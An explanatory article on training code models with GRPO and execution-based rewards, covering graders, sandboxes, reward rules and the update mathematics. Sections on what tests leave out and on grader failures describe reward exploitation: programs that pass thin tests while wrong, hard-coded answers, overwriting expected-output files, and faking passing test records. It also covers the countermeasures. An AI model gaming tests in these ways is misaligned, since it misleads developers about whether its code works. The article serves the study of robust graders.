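# Reinforcement learning for code models with execution-based rewards: GRPO training and reward exploitation

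## How a language model is trained by running the code it writes

Reinforcement learning with execution-based rewards is a method of training language models to program. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. During this training, the model writes programs, a computer runs them against tests, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make programs that did well more probable. One widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

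In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over the programs it may write. A *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, which can be a single program or the whole session of an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. The *reward* is a number that scores the rollout, and an *execution-based reward* is one that software computes from what happens when the program runs. The *grader* is all the software that produces this reward, including the sealed-off environment (the sandbox) in which the program runs and the rule that turns results into a score. Most graders for code rely on *unit tests*. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a unit test as an input paired with the output that a correct program must return for it.

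### One training step

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. The grader has three tests, with the inputs [3, 1, 2], [5, 5, 1] and [9, −4, 0] and the sorted list as the expected output for each. The training software gives the task description to the policy and samples four programs, which differ because sampling is random.

| Program | Result in the tests | Reward | Push on its probability |
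|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the language's built-in sorting function | Passes all three | 1 | Up |
| Goes through the list once and swaps neighbours that are out of order | Returns [5, 1, 5] for the second input | 0 | Down |
| Lacks a closing bracket | Does not run | 0 | Down |
| Puts the first three numbers in order with three comparisons | Passes all three | 1 | Up |

The mean reward is 0.5. Two programs lie half a point above it and two lie half a point below. The difference between a rollout's reward and some baseline is its *advantage*, and in GRPO the baseline is the mean of the *group*, the set of rollouts for the same task. (GRPO also divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards.)

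The last step is to use the four numbers to change the model's weights, of which there may be billions. The test results can't be differentiated directly because they don't vary smoothly with the weights. A missing bracket, for example, takes a program from pass to fail with nothing in between. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard solution, the *policy gradient*. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which do vary smoothly with the weights. The algorithm therefore calculates which small change in the weights would make a given program more probable, multiplies that change by the program's advantage, and adds up the results over all rollouts. A negative advantage reverses the direction of the change. This basic form of the algorithm uses neither the reason a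 program failed nor a corrected version of it.

Real training steps are larger. For R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each step used 32 questions with 16 outputs per question, or 512 rollouts (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts in all. Many of the questions were mathematics or science. The coding tasks for the R1 models were 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 bug-fixing problems, and the grader ran the answers against test cases.

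### How this differs from imitation and from human ratings

The more familiar way to teach a model to program is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The training data pair each problem with a reference program, and training raises the probability of each next token in that program. Le and colleagues see two faults in this method. First, the model always continues correct text during training but continues its own text in use, so small errors accumulate. Second, the objective measures closeness to the reference, which is a poor guide to whether a program works. A copy of the reference with one wrong sign scores better than a correct program written in an unusual style.

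Guo and colleagues add that human examples limit what a model can learn, and that written solutions tend to leave out the checking and backtracking that produced them. Execution-based training doesn't have this limit, but it needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. If all 16 attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the group's mean, so the tests provide no basis for favoring one attempt over another. This is one reason many developers train a model to imitate examples before they use reinforcement learning. Le and colleagues first trained their model on reference programs for up to ten passes through the data. R1-Zero is a well-known exception that skipped the imitation phase.

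Reinforcement learning can also take its reward from human ratings. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second neural network (the reward model) is trained to predict their judgements, and the policy is then trained on those predictions. This suits qualities like helpfulness, for which nobody can write a test. But the reward is only a prediction, and over long training the policy can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. Guo and colleagues observed this in large-scale training and did not use neural reward models for their reasoning tasks. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, they used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because more steps risked the same problem.

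*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) uses the now common name "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards" for training on checkable answers. The name covers both mathematics problems, where the grader compares the final answer with a known one, and code that must pass unit tests.

### Why code suits the method

Running a program requires no human judge and, if the program is short, very little compute. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, contrast code with healthcare and autonomous driving, where every interaction with the real world is expensive. They argue that unit tests give feedback at no notable cost, so a training system can keep sampling new programs from the current policy instead of relying on a fixed collection. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, also stresses that the feedback is deterministic,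 meaning the same program should get the same result each time.

Both advantages weaken as the tasks grow. Getting the same result on every run takes work once a task involves a whole computer environment, with time limits and installed packages. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model for coding and agent work, describes a test for admitting command-line terminal tasks. The reference solution must earn full reward in all five runs, and a script that does nothing must earn zero in all five.

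The time and computation needed to test code depend on what is being run. A contest solution is one short program, but a change to a large piece of software may require a long build and a long test suite. Guo and colleagues say they did not apply reinforcement learning to software engineering on a large scale because evaluation was too slow. As a result, DeepSeek-R1 showed no great improvement on software-engineering benchmarks over DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model.

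### From single functions to whole repositories

The systems of 2022 and 2023 have been superseded, but later ones followed their pattern. CodeRL, which Le and colleagues built at Salesforce, treated the language model as a policy and took its reward from unit tests. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the test outcome and helped distribute the reward across the program's tokens. The model had 770 million parameters and set a record at the time by solving 2.69% of the problems in APPS, a collection of 10,000 coding problems, with one attempt at each.

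PPOCoder, by Shojaee and colleagues, switched to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy. It also rewarded programs for structural similarity to a reference solution, because a test result that comes only at the end of a program is a sparse signal. RLTF, by Liu and colleagues at Tencent, sampled new programs throughout training. When an error message identified a particular line, RLTF penalised only that line.

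PPO normally needs a value model, a second network about as large as the policy, which estimates the reward to expect from an unfinished text. In 2024 researchers at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in work on mathematics problems. GRPO replaces the value model with the group's mean reward. Guo and colleagues cite savings in memory and computation as one reason for this. They also argue that the expected reward is inherently hard to estimate when a long answer may revise or contradict its own beginning.

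DeepSeek-R1 then made this training method widely known. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Scientific American, 2025), one researcher said that R1 might have influenced almost all reinforcement learning on language models that year.

*SWE-RL* (2025) describes itself as the first approach to scale reinforcement learning to real-world software engineering, using data from public code changes on GitHub. It avoided the burden of running the code by basing the reward on how similar the model's change was to the one the developers had made. This reward has the same weakness that Le and colleagues had found in imitation, because a correct fix can look quite different from the original.

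Training with execution needs a good deal more for each task. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) lists the parts:

- a description of the bug or the missing feature
- a snapshot of the whole codebase
- a container, meaning a packaged environment in which the code runs
- tests that check whether the issue is resolved, and regression tests that check whether everything else still works.

The Reflection Team turns this into a condition that software can check. The issue's tests must fail before the developers' change and pass after it, and tests that already passed must still pass.

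Building such environments was the bottleneck for a while. In March 2025, *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* reported that existing collections were limited to a few thousand tasks from at most a thousand repositories. Later that year, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* described Qwen3-Coder, a model whose developers ran 20,000 environments in parallel, and DeepSWE, an agent rewarded only for verified completion of the task. The *GLM-5* report (2026) describes more than 10,000 environments from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages.

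The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a run of more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, roughly twenty times as many as R1-Zero used, on a pool of nearly a million tasks in coding and other fields. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, but about one training step in five included at least one rollout that had taken more than six hours. The training software kept updating the model while long rollouts were still in progress. The slow evaluation that held DeepSeek back in 2025 has become an engineering problem with known solutions, though they still require a very large number of processors.

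### What the tests leave out

Even with larger tasks and more computing power, each test still checks a program's behaviour on a particular input. A set of tests therefore checks only a sample of that behaviour, and the person who set the task usually wanted the program to work on other inputs too.

The fourth program in the sorting example sorts only the first three numbers of a list and leaves the rest alone, so it mishandles [4, 3, 2, 1]. But every test contains exactly three numbers, so the program receives full reward and the same advantage as the correct program. A wrong program that passes every test is called a *false pass*.

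In 2022 Le and colleagues warned that programs that pass the example tests in a problem description may still fail more thorough hidden tests. They also noted that a benchmark that shows the model its three tests might occasionally encourage solutions with hard-coded answers. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats thin test coverage as central to the problem, because faulty code passes the tests, training reinforces it, and the policy gets worse.

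A *misspecified reward* is a reward that differs from the intended goal. The sorting reward would be misspecified even if every rollout called the built-in function. An *exploit* is a way to obtain the reward without doing the intended task, such as the three-number program or a program that looks up the three expected answers. Many papers use the term "reward hack" instead. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) defines reward hacking similarly, as the use of flaws in a reward function to score highly without meeting the underlying objective.

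A reward can also be misspecified without being exploitable. If the sorting tests required a specific error message for an empty list, but the task description didn't mention it, the tests would reject correct programs without creating a shortcut to the reward.

These definitions don't require an intention to cheat. The three-number program could be a calculated shortcut or an ordinary oversight, and there is no sharp line between an exploit and a bug that the tests happen to miss. The policy gradient treats both alike because the reward is its only measure of a program's quality.

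The distinction does matter for repairs. Adding a few longer lists to the tests would catch both sorting exploits, but no number of added tests would stop a program that can overwrite the file of expected outputs. The Reflection Team therefore requires graders both to check every requirement of the task and to resist manipulation. It repairs or removes tasks whose graders prove faulty, and when a second model flags a rollout as having exploited the grader, it removes that rollout's reward for correctness.

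## Running the program and turning the result into a reward

The policy outputs text, so the grader has to convert each rollout into a number for the policy gradient. It does this in a fixed sequence of steps, any of which can go wrong. It finds the program in the answer, starts a sandbox, runs the program on the test inputs under time and memory limits, compares the outputs with the expected ones, and combines the verdicts into a reward.

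### Finding the code in the answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before its answer, and the answer usually mixes code with explanation. Graders therefore look for the code in a fenced block, which is a passage between two marker lines. The first marker line can name the programming language.

A short open-source grader from ByteDance (2025) deletes the reasoning text, reads the language from the first code block label, and assumes Python if it finds none. It accepts the label "python" but not "py", so a correct program labeled "py" scores 0. Although the grader deletes the reasoning text, its search for the label still covers that text. If a model sketches an idea in a C++ block and then answers in Python, the grader treats the answer as C++.

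Parsing an answer takes more rules when it contains several files. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write and repair C++ programs by returning complete replacement files. The parser checks each file name against the list of files the model may change. In strict mode, it rejects an answer that names a forbidden file or gives the same file twice. In lenient mode, it skips the forbidden file, keeps the last copy of a repeated file and records a formatting error. If the program passes every check but the answer had a recoverable formatting error, the reward is 0.975 instead of 1.

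Other systems reward the format separately. A Chinese-language guide to the Swift training toolkit, *GRPO代码训练* ("GRPO code training"), weights the test result at 1.0 and the presence of a code block at 0.1.

### The sandbox and its limits

Generated programs can loop forever, fill the memory or delete files, so the grader runs them in isolation. When training *NousCoder-14B*, a model for programming contests, Nous Research ran each rollout in its own container. It also tried one container per test, which would have let it run the three to five hardest tests first and stop at the first failure. That saves a lot of work when a problem has hundreds of tests, but starting so many containers was too slow and expensive. Stopping early also works only if a single failure determines the reward, because a grader that gives credit for each passed test has to run them all.

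Nous Research allowed a program 15 seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory on each test. Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, allowed 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes, and cut off network access. These limits are part of the task even if the description doesn't mention them. A tight time limit rejects correct but slow programs, while a loose one accepts inefficient algorithms and slows training.

### Feeding inputs and comparing outputs

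Some tests call a function with given arguments, as in the sorting example. In contest problems, the program usually reads its input as text and prints its answer, which the grader compares with a stored output.

The sample problem in the Swift guide shows how this comparison can go wrong. Given a list of binary words, the program must reverse as few as possible so that they can all be arranged in a chain, with each word starting with the last character of the one before. No two words may end up the same. The first list is 0001, 1000, 0011, 0111, and reversing either the third or the fourth word works. The problem statement allows any valid answer, but the stored output contains only the third. A grader that compares text would fail a correct program for printing "4". It might also fail one for leaving out an optional blank line. Such problems need a checker, a small program that tests whether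 an answer is valid.

For a few tasks, the grader can test every possible input. Mishra and colleagues did this for an exercise on scoring throws of five dice. Their checker tries all 7,776 ordered throws in each of twelve scoring categories.

### When the grader itself breaks down

A sandbox can crash or lose its connection while running a correct program. The ByteDance grader retries after some server errors, making up to three attempts in total. If they all fail, it returns 0, the same score it gives a program that fails every test.

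Suppose that in a group of four rollouts, two pass, one fails and one crashes the sandbox. If a pass earns 1 and the failed and crashed rollouts get 0, the group's mean is 0.5. The crashed rollout's reward is 0.5 below the mean, so training makes its program less likely, although nobody knows whether the program works. *Code-A1* (2026) describes retrying up to five times and then giving a reward of zero. Its justification is that all rollouts in the group then share the same reward and nothing is learned from them, but this is true only if every rollout in the group gets zero.

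Mishra and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the crashed rollout the mean reward of the valid ones, which here is two thirds. Its advantage is then zero, and the baseline for the other three does not change. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei training framework for coding agents, instead gives such rollouts zero weight in the update.

The opposite error is to record a pass when the tests never finished. In one exercise, Mishra and colleagues have the test software write its twelve results as a 12-bit string, followed directly by a completion marker containing a fresh random token. If the software reports success without a valid record, the grader logs an infrastructure error. The random token also makes it harder for a program to fake a passing record.

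### Code-R1, a small open system

Liu and Zhang (2025) published *Code-R1*, a complete pipeline that runs on one machine with eight GPUs. It contains a set of tasks with tests, a sandbox and a GRPO training script.

They chose a sandbox by balancing reliability, speed and security. Reliability mattered because graders under heavy load can hit time limits or operating-system limits for reasons unrelated to the program being graded. Running Python in Docker, a common container system, was generally reliable but handled only about 20 samples per second on 192 processor cores. They settled on Firejail, a Linux tool that restricts an ordinary process without needing a container.

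The training set has 12,000 tasks. About 2,000 come from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises whose tests the developers found generally reliable. The other 10,000 remained after the developers checked 26,000 tasks from TACO, a larger collection of programming problems. They name three sources of noise: wrong tests, problems that can't be solved from the text (for example, because an image is missing), and differences between the environment a test was written for and the one it runs in. They recommend testing the data and the sandbox together on every new machine before training.

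The usual way to check a task is to run a known solution. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who trained the contest model DeepCoder in 2025, found flawed or missing tests in several popular collections, so they kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. This check catches tests that reject correct code, but not tests that accept everything. Mishra and colleagues therefore run broken programs as well. For an exercise about bank accounts, one broken program keeps the old balance when an account is reopened, and another accepts a deposit of zero. The known solution must pass, and each broken program must fail at the expected stage.

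Liu and Zhang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a general model, on the LeetCode tasks alone and raised its average score on three coding benchmarks from 57.1 to 61.2. Training on all 12,000 tasks raised it to 62.5. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME averaged 39.9 after training on a larger, unfiltered collection. Liu and Zhang think their validated data and sandbox probably explain the gap, but Eurus started from a model specialised in mathematics, so the comparison can't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of the starting model.

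### All tests, or a fraction of them

Once the grader has a verdict for each test, it has to produce one number. Let *K* be the number of tests and *p* the number that the program passes. The two simplest rules are:

- all or nothing: R = 1 if p = K, and R = 0 otherwise
- fraction of tests: R = p / K.

Many systems shift the reward scale to include negative values. Nous Research gives +1 to a program that passes every test and −1 to any other. In their twelve-check exercise, Mishra and colleagues count +1 for each passed check and −1 for each failed one, then take the average. A program that passes p checks therefore scores 2p/12 − 1, so ten passes give two thirds. GRPO mostly cancels these shifts because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

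The choice between the two rules matters much more. For example, a task with a yes/no answer might have ten tests, six of which have the answer "NO".

| Program | Tests passed | All or nothing | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prints "NO" | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Uses the right algorithm with an indexing mistake | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 10 | 1 | 1 |

If a group contains only programs that ignore their input and programs that are nearly correct, the all-or-nothing rule gives every rollout a 0. A group whose rewards are all equal gives the model nothing to learn from and is called a *silent group*. The fraction rule does produce an update here, but it makes the programs that ignore their input more probable and the nearly correct ones less probable.

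Part of the trouble is what counts as one test. Contest problems often put many cases into one input, as the binary-words problem does with four lists. If the ten yes/no cases were split into two files of five, and each file had both "YES" and "NO" among its correct answers, the program that always prints "NO" would fail both files and score 0 under either rule.

The same thing happens with less obvious shortcuts, as Li, Liu and colleagues found in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026). One task was to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12,345. One program multiplied the whole grid into a single enormous integer and then divided by the number at each position. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, so it scored higher than an attempt that was closer to the reference solution but had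 a logical error.

A language model sorted the failed programs from 392 tasks on which no rollout passed every test. In 318 of these tasks, the group of rollouts included both programs that small repairs could fix and programs with a fundamentally unsuitable approach. In 116 of those 318 tasks (36.5%), the best unsuitable program passed more tests than the best repairable one.

They also trained models under both rules with everything else held constant. The fraction rule led early on, but the lead faded. With GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, one attempt solved 40.9% of test problems after training with the fraction rule and 40.6% after training with the all-or-nothing rule. Given 16 attempts, the models solved 55.6% and 57.6%. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, the single-attempt results were 44.2% and 46.4%. Giving harder tests more weight did not help either. These are small models on contest-style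 problems, but the results are a reason not to treat the share of tests passed as a measure of how close a program is to being finished.

### Credit for how far the program gets

Kadam's reward gives partial credit of another kind. *Option-GRPO* trains a model to use software libraries it hardly knows, starting from their source code and without human-written tests. The reward depends mainly on how far execution gets:

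| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The code does not parse | 0.0 |
| It parses, but its imports fail | 0.1 |
| It stops with a runtime error | 0.3 |
| It runs but returns nothing | 0.5 |
| It returns a value of the expected type | 0.7 |
| It passes the property-based tests | 1.0 |

A property-based test checks a general rule instead of one stored answer. Kadam's software generates these tests from the library's type annotations, which state what kind of data each function takes and returns. The tests check, for example, that the output has the right type and shape and that running the code twice gives the same result.

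The ladder of partial rewards suits a model that can't yet write working calls to the library, because a program that at least imports the right modules scores higher than one that doesn't parse. But a program can get most of the reward without solving the task. For example, one that returns an empty table instead of the filtered table the task calls for could score 0.7.

A program can reach the top rung and still be wrong. Kadam compared the outputs of passing programs with reference outputs and found that they matched in 91.2% of cases, but in only 76.6% for the hardest tasks, which require complete programs. The total reward also includes terms for code quality and, in the last phase of training, for agreement with the other rollouts in the group. The agreement term is meant to help where the property tests are too weak, but it can also reward a mistake that most of the group makes.

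### Rewards for speed

When the aim is fast code, the grader has to time the program as well as check it. *AutoVecCoder* (2026) deals with code that processes several pieces of data in one instruction. Its grader first checks that the program behaves like a plain version of the same code. Only then does it time the program, three times on a processor core reserved for the purpose, and average the speedup:

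speedup = running time of the plain version / running time of the new version

Checking correctness before speed matters because a program that skips the work is very fast. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same safeguard in its reward for contest problems. A program that fails a correctness test gets −1, and a correct one gets 1 − q, where q is its rank among human solutions, from 0 for the fastest to 1 for the slowest.

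They use ranks because raw running times were a poor signal. The original contest tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could decide the reward. Timing programs on the training machines was too unreliable, because when they timed unchanged code again, its rank moved by 41 percentage points on average. They therefore generated tests with larger inputs and moved the timing to separate machines.

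After ordinary correctness training, 18.0% of a 7-billion-parameter model's programs were both correct and in the faster half of human solutions. The larger tests alone raised this to 20.6%. Adding a reward for raw running time raised it to 21.7% at best and lowered plain correctness by about four points. The best ranking reward, which required a program to place in the fastest 30%, reached 31.3% with no loss of correctness.

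### Changes to a whole repository

When an agent works on existing software, the grader should evaluate the final state of the code. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually build a training environment for this. They find an issue (a bug report or feature request) that someone has already fixed in a public project. They reset the project to the *base commit*, a saved version from before the fix, and give the agent the issue. When the agent finishes, the grader runs tests that the agent has not seen.

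The tests fall into two sets. Fail-to-pass tests fail at the base commit and must pass after the agent's change. Pass-to-pass tests already pass at the base commit and must still pass after the change. *SWE-World* (2026) gives the reward as 1 if every test in both sets passes and 0 otherwise.

Using the fraction of tests passed as the reward would be a particularly bad choice here. Suppose a task has 2 fail-to-pass and 98 pass-to-pass tests. An agent that changes nothing would earn 0.98, while one that fixes the bug but breaks three pass-to-pass tests would earn 0.97.

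Both sets come from running the tests with and without the developers' fix. *SWE-Next* (2026) drops tasks whose environment can't be built reliably or whose test runs crash or time out. *BeyondSWE* (2026) runs the relevant tests five times and discards tasks whose results vary between runs.

The practical difficulties are greater for whole projects than for single programs. Together AI's *DeepSWE* agent (2025) trained on 4,500 tasks, each with its own container image. One training step started 512 containers, and the load from several parallel experiments eventually crashed Docker. To save time, the grader ran only a selection of the tests and stopped after 5 minutes, compared with 30 in the official benchmark. A correct change to a project with a slow test suite could therefore receive no reward.

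Du and colleagues start every rollout in a fresh sandbox and set separate time limits for preparation, the agent's work and the final tests. They package everything the tests need into the container image, because a test that downloads a component can fail if the network is down. They also hide the project's version history while the agent works, because the history may contain the fix.

Developers disagree about what to do when an agent runs out of time or steps. Together AI excludes such rollouts from the update even if the tests pass, arguing that an agent can make a correct change by chance and then edit unrelated files. Du and colleagues exclude only rollouts that fail for technical reasons, and keep valid but unfinished ones. Under their rule, an agent that reaches the limit without fixing the bug gets a reward of 0, and the rollout is used in the update.

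## The GRPO update, step by step

After grading, each rollout has a reward. GRPO uses the rollouts and their rewards to update the policy's weights. Most parts of its update formula come from older algorithms. The core is the policy gradient, and the other parts make the gradient estimate less noisy or limit how much one batch of rollouts can change the policy.

### From rewards to a direction

Let P(y) be the probability that the policy writes program y for a given task, and R(y) the reward for that program. The reward to expect on average is

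J = Σ P(y) × R(y)

where the sum runs over every program the policy could write. Training should raise J. Take one weight of the model, θ. Changing θ changes the probabilities but not the rewards, because the grader's verdict on a program doesn't depend on which model wrote it. The slope of J is therefore

dJ/dθ = Σ R(y) × dP(y)/dθ

Nobody can add up this sum, since there are far too many possible programs. But the derivative of log P is (dP/dθ) / P, so P × d(log P)/dθ can replace dP/dθ:

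dJ/dθ = Σ P(y) × R(y) × d(log P(y))/dθ

Each term now contains the factor P(y), so the sum is an average over programs sampled from the policy, and we can estimate it from a handful of samples. The logarithm also turns the product of token probabilities into a sum with one term per token, which is easy to differentiate.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same derivation for longer interactions, where the environment responds between the model's actions. The environment's responses don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the derivative. The output of a coding agent's commands therefore adds nothing to the gradient. Together AI masked such text when training DeepSWE.

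### Why a baseline does no harm

Now subtract a fixed number b from every reward. This changes the slope by

−b × Σ P(y) × d(log P(y))/dθ = −b × Σ dP(y)/dθ = −b × d(Σ P(y))/dθ

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the last derivative is zero. On average, the update points in the same direction with or without the baseline.

The baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. For example, a model might have a single weight and be able to write only two programs, A and B, each with probability one half. A passes and gets a reward of 1, while B fails and gets 0. Raising the weight raises log P(A) at a rate of 0.5 and lowers log P(B) at the same rate. Without a baseline, sampling A gives an estimated slope of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and sampling B gives 0. The average, 0.25, is correct, but no single sample gives it. With a baseline of 0.5, A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B gives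 (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every sample gives the correct slope. The noise never cancels perfectly in real models, but a baseline close to the expected reward reduces it for the same reason.

The proof requires only that b not depend on the program whose reward it is subtracted from. The group mean slightly violates this condition because it includes each program's own reward.

### A group of eight programs

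GRPO samples G programs for the same task and gives program i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, uses this formula. Suppose G is 8 and two programs pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8), which is 0.433.

| | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
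|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 passing programs | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Each of the 6 failing programs | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The advantages add up to zero, so the large positive advantages of the two passing programs balance the smaller negative advantages of the six failing ones.

Suppose these eight programs are the only ones the policy can write, each with probability 12.5%, and that each has its own adjustable weight, with probability proportional to e raised to that weight. One update with a step size of 0.8 raises each passing program to 14.8% and lowers each failing one to 11.7%, so the chance of writing a passing program rises from 25% to 29.6%. In a real model, all programs depend on the same weights, so the update also changes the probabilities of programs that weren't sampled. For example, if both passing programs sort the data first, other programs that begin by sorting become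 more likely too.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for rewards of 0 and 1, the whole group's update equals the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by a difference: the average direction that makes the passing programs more likely, minus the average direction that makes the failing ones more likely. The standard deviation here is 0.433. It would be 0.5 if four of the eight programs passed, and it is zero in a silent group.

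### The leave-one-out baseline

REINFORCE, an older method, is the plain policy gradient with a baseline. Its leave-one-out version (RLOO) sets the baseline for each program to the mean reward of the *other* programs in the group. That baseline doesn't depend on the program being scored, so the proof above applies exactly.

GRPO's group mean turns out to be nearly the same thing. Call the leave-one-out baseline bᵢ. The other G − 1 programs have total reward (G − 1) × bᵢ, so the group's mean is

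mean = (Rᵢ + (G − 1) × bᵢ) / G

Subtracting this from Rᵢ gives

Rᵢ − mean = ((G − 1) / G) × (Rᵢ − bᵢ)

In the group of eight, a passing program has one other passing program among the remaining seven, so its leave-one-out advantage is 1 − 1/7 = 6/7. Multiplying by 7/8 gives 0.75, as in the table. For a failing program, two of the other seven pass, so the leave-one-out advantage is 0 − 2/7 = −2/7, and multiplying by 7/8 gives −0.25.

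Including a program's own reward in the mean scales the update by (G − 1)/G without changing its direction. This factor is the same for every program and task, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes how much each task counts, because the standard deviation varies from task to task.

### Reusing rollouts: the probability ratio

Sampling programs is expensive, so it is tempting to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the programs. The correction is to multiply each advantage by a ratio:

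ρ = probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that sampled the rollout

GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old policy, which generated the sample. A token that is twice as likely under the current policy counts double. Before the first update, the ratio is 1 for every token, and the formula reduces to the ordinary policy gradient.

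The correction becomes unreliable as the two policies move apart. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, warned that repeated updates on the same data often change a policy destructively. Their remedy was to *clip* the ratio, and GRPO inherited it. For each token, the quantity to maximise is the smaller of two numbers:

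min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, or 0.8 to 1.2 when ε = 0.2. When the clipped term is smaller than the unclipped one, the objective uses the clipped term, which doesn't change with the weights and so contributes no gradient for that token.

| | ρ below 0.8 | ρ from 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Push up | Push up | No push |
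| Negative advantage | No push | Push down | Push down |

Clipping stops an update from changing a token's probability further only if that probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. If earlier updates have made a token from a passing program much less likely, clipping does not limit how strongly the next one pushes its probability back up.

In the eight-program example, each program is a single choice, so it has a single ratio. After the first update, the passing programs have a ratio of 1.18, which is inside the clipping range. A second update on the same rollouts raises the ratio to 1.41. Clipping didn't prevent this overshoot because the ratio was still below 1.2 when the software calculated the update. In the third update, clipping removes the passing programs' contribution to the gradient. The chance of writing a passing program rises only from 35.2% to 36.8%,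 entirely because the update makes failing programs less likely. Without clipping, it would have reached 41.8%.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping, largely because of a very bad result on one task, and 0.82 with ε = 0.2. Those networks were small and trained from scratch, and language models seem to need clipping less. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human preferences and found that clipping was active less than 5% of the time and that removing it made no meaningful difference to learning.

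Clipping matters more when each batch is used for more updates. *DeepSeekMath* describes a single update per batch, so the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for mathematics from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made 16 updates per batch. The ratio is also needed when the policy is updated before long rollouts finish, as in the agent training described in the Beam report.

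### The KL penalty

Clipping limits the change from one batch to the next, but many small changes can still add up to a large one. The original GRPO therefore also has a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the policy with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. For each token, let q be its probability under the reference model and p its probability under the current policy. The penalty is

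D = q/p − log(q/p) − 1

If the two probabilities are equal, D is zero. If the policy has raised a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, D is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. D is never negative, and its average over sampled tokens is an unbiased estimate of the divergence.

The complete GRPO objective for one task is then

average over the G rollouts of { average over the rollout's tokens of [ min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × D ] }

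The number β sets the weight of the penalty, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. (The inner average divides by the length of the rollout, which has side effects of its own.)

The KL penalty was introduced in training on human ratings to limit drift towards overrated answers. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* moved it into the objective, so the advantages compare only rewards. Its iterative version of GRPO also replaced the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round, so the penalty limited drift within a round but not over the whole of training.

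### What PPO does with a second network

PPO uses the same ratio and clipping but calculates the advantage from the predictions of its value model. In the simplest setting, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the reward the value model predicted at that point.

Suppose the value model predicts a 0.25 chance of passing at the start of a program and 0.7 once the tokens written so far establish a suitable algorithm. If the program passes, the first tokens get an advantage of 0.75 and the later ones only 0.3, because success was already likely. Other settings rely more on the change between successive predictions, so most of the credit goes to the tokens that raised the prediction from 0.25 to 0.7. GRPO gives every token in a passing program the same advantage, including those in a useless comment.

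PPO's per-token credit is only as accurate as its value model's predictions. *DeepSeekMath* points out that the reward usually arrives at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every earlier one. According to Ahmadian and colleagues, PPO has to hold up to four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the value model and the reward model. Using test results as the reward removes the reward model, and GRPO removes the value model. The reference model is needed only for the KL penalty, so without that penalty only the policy is left.

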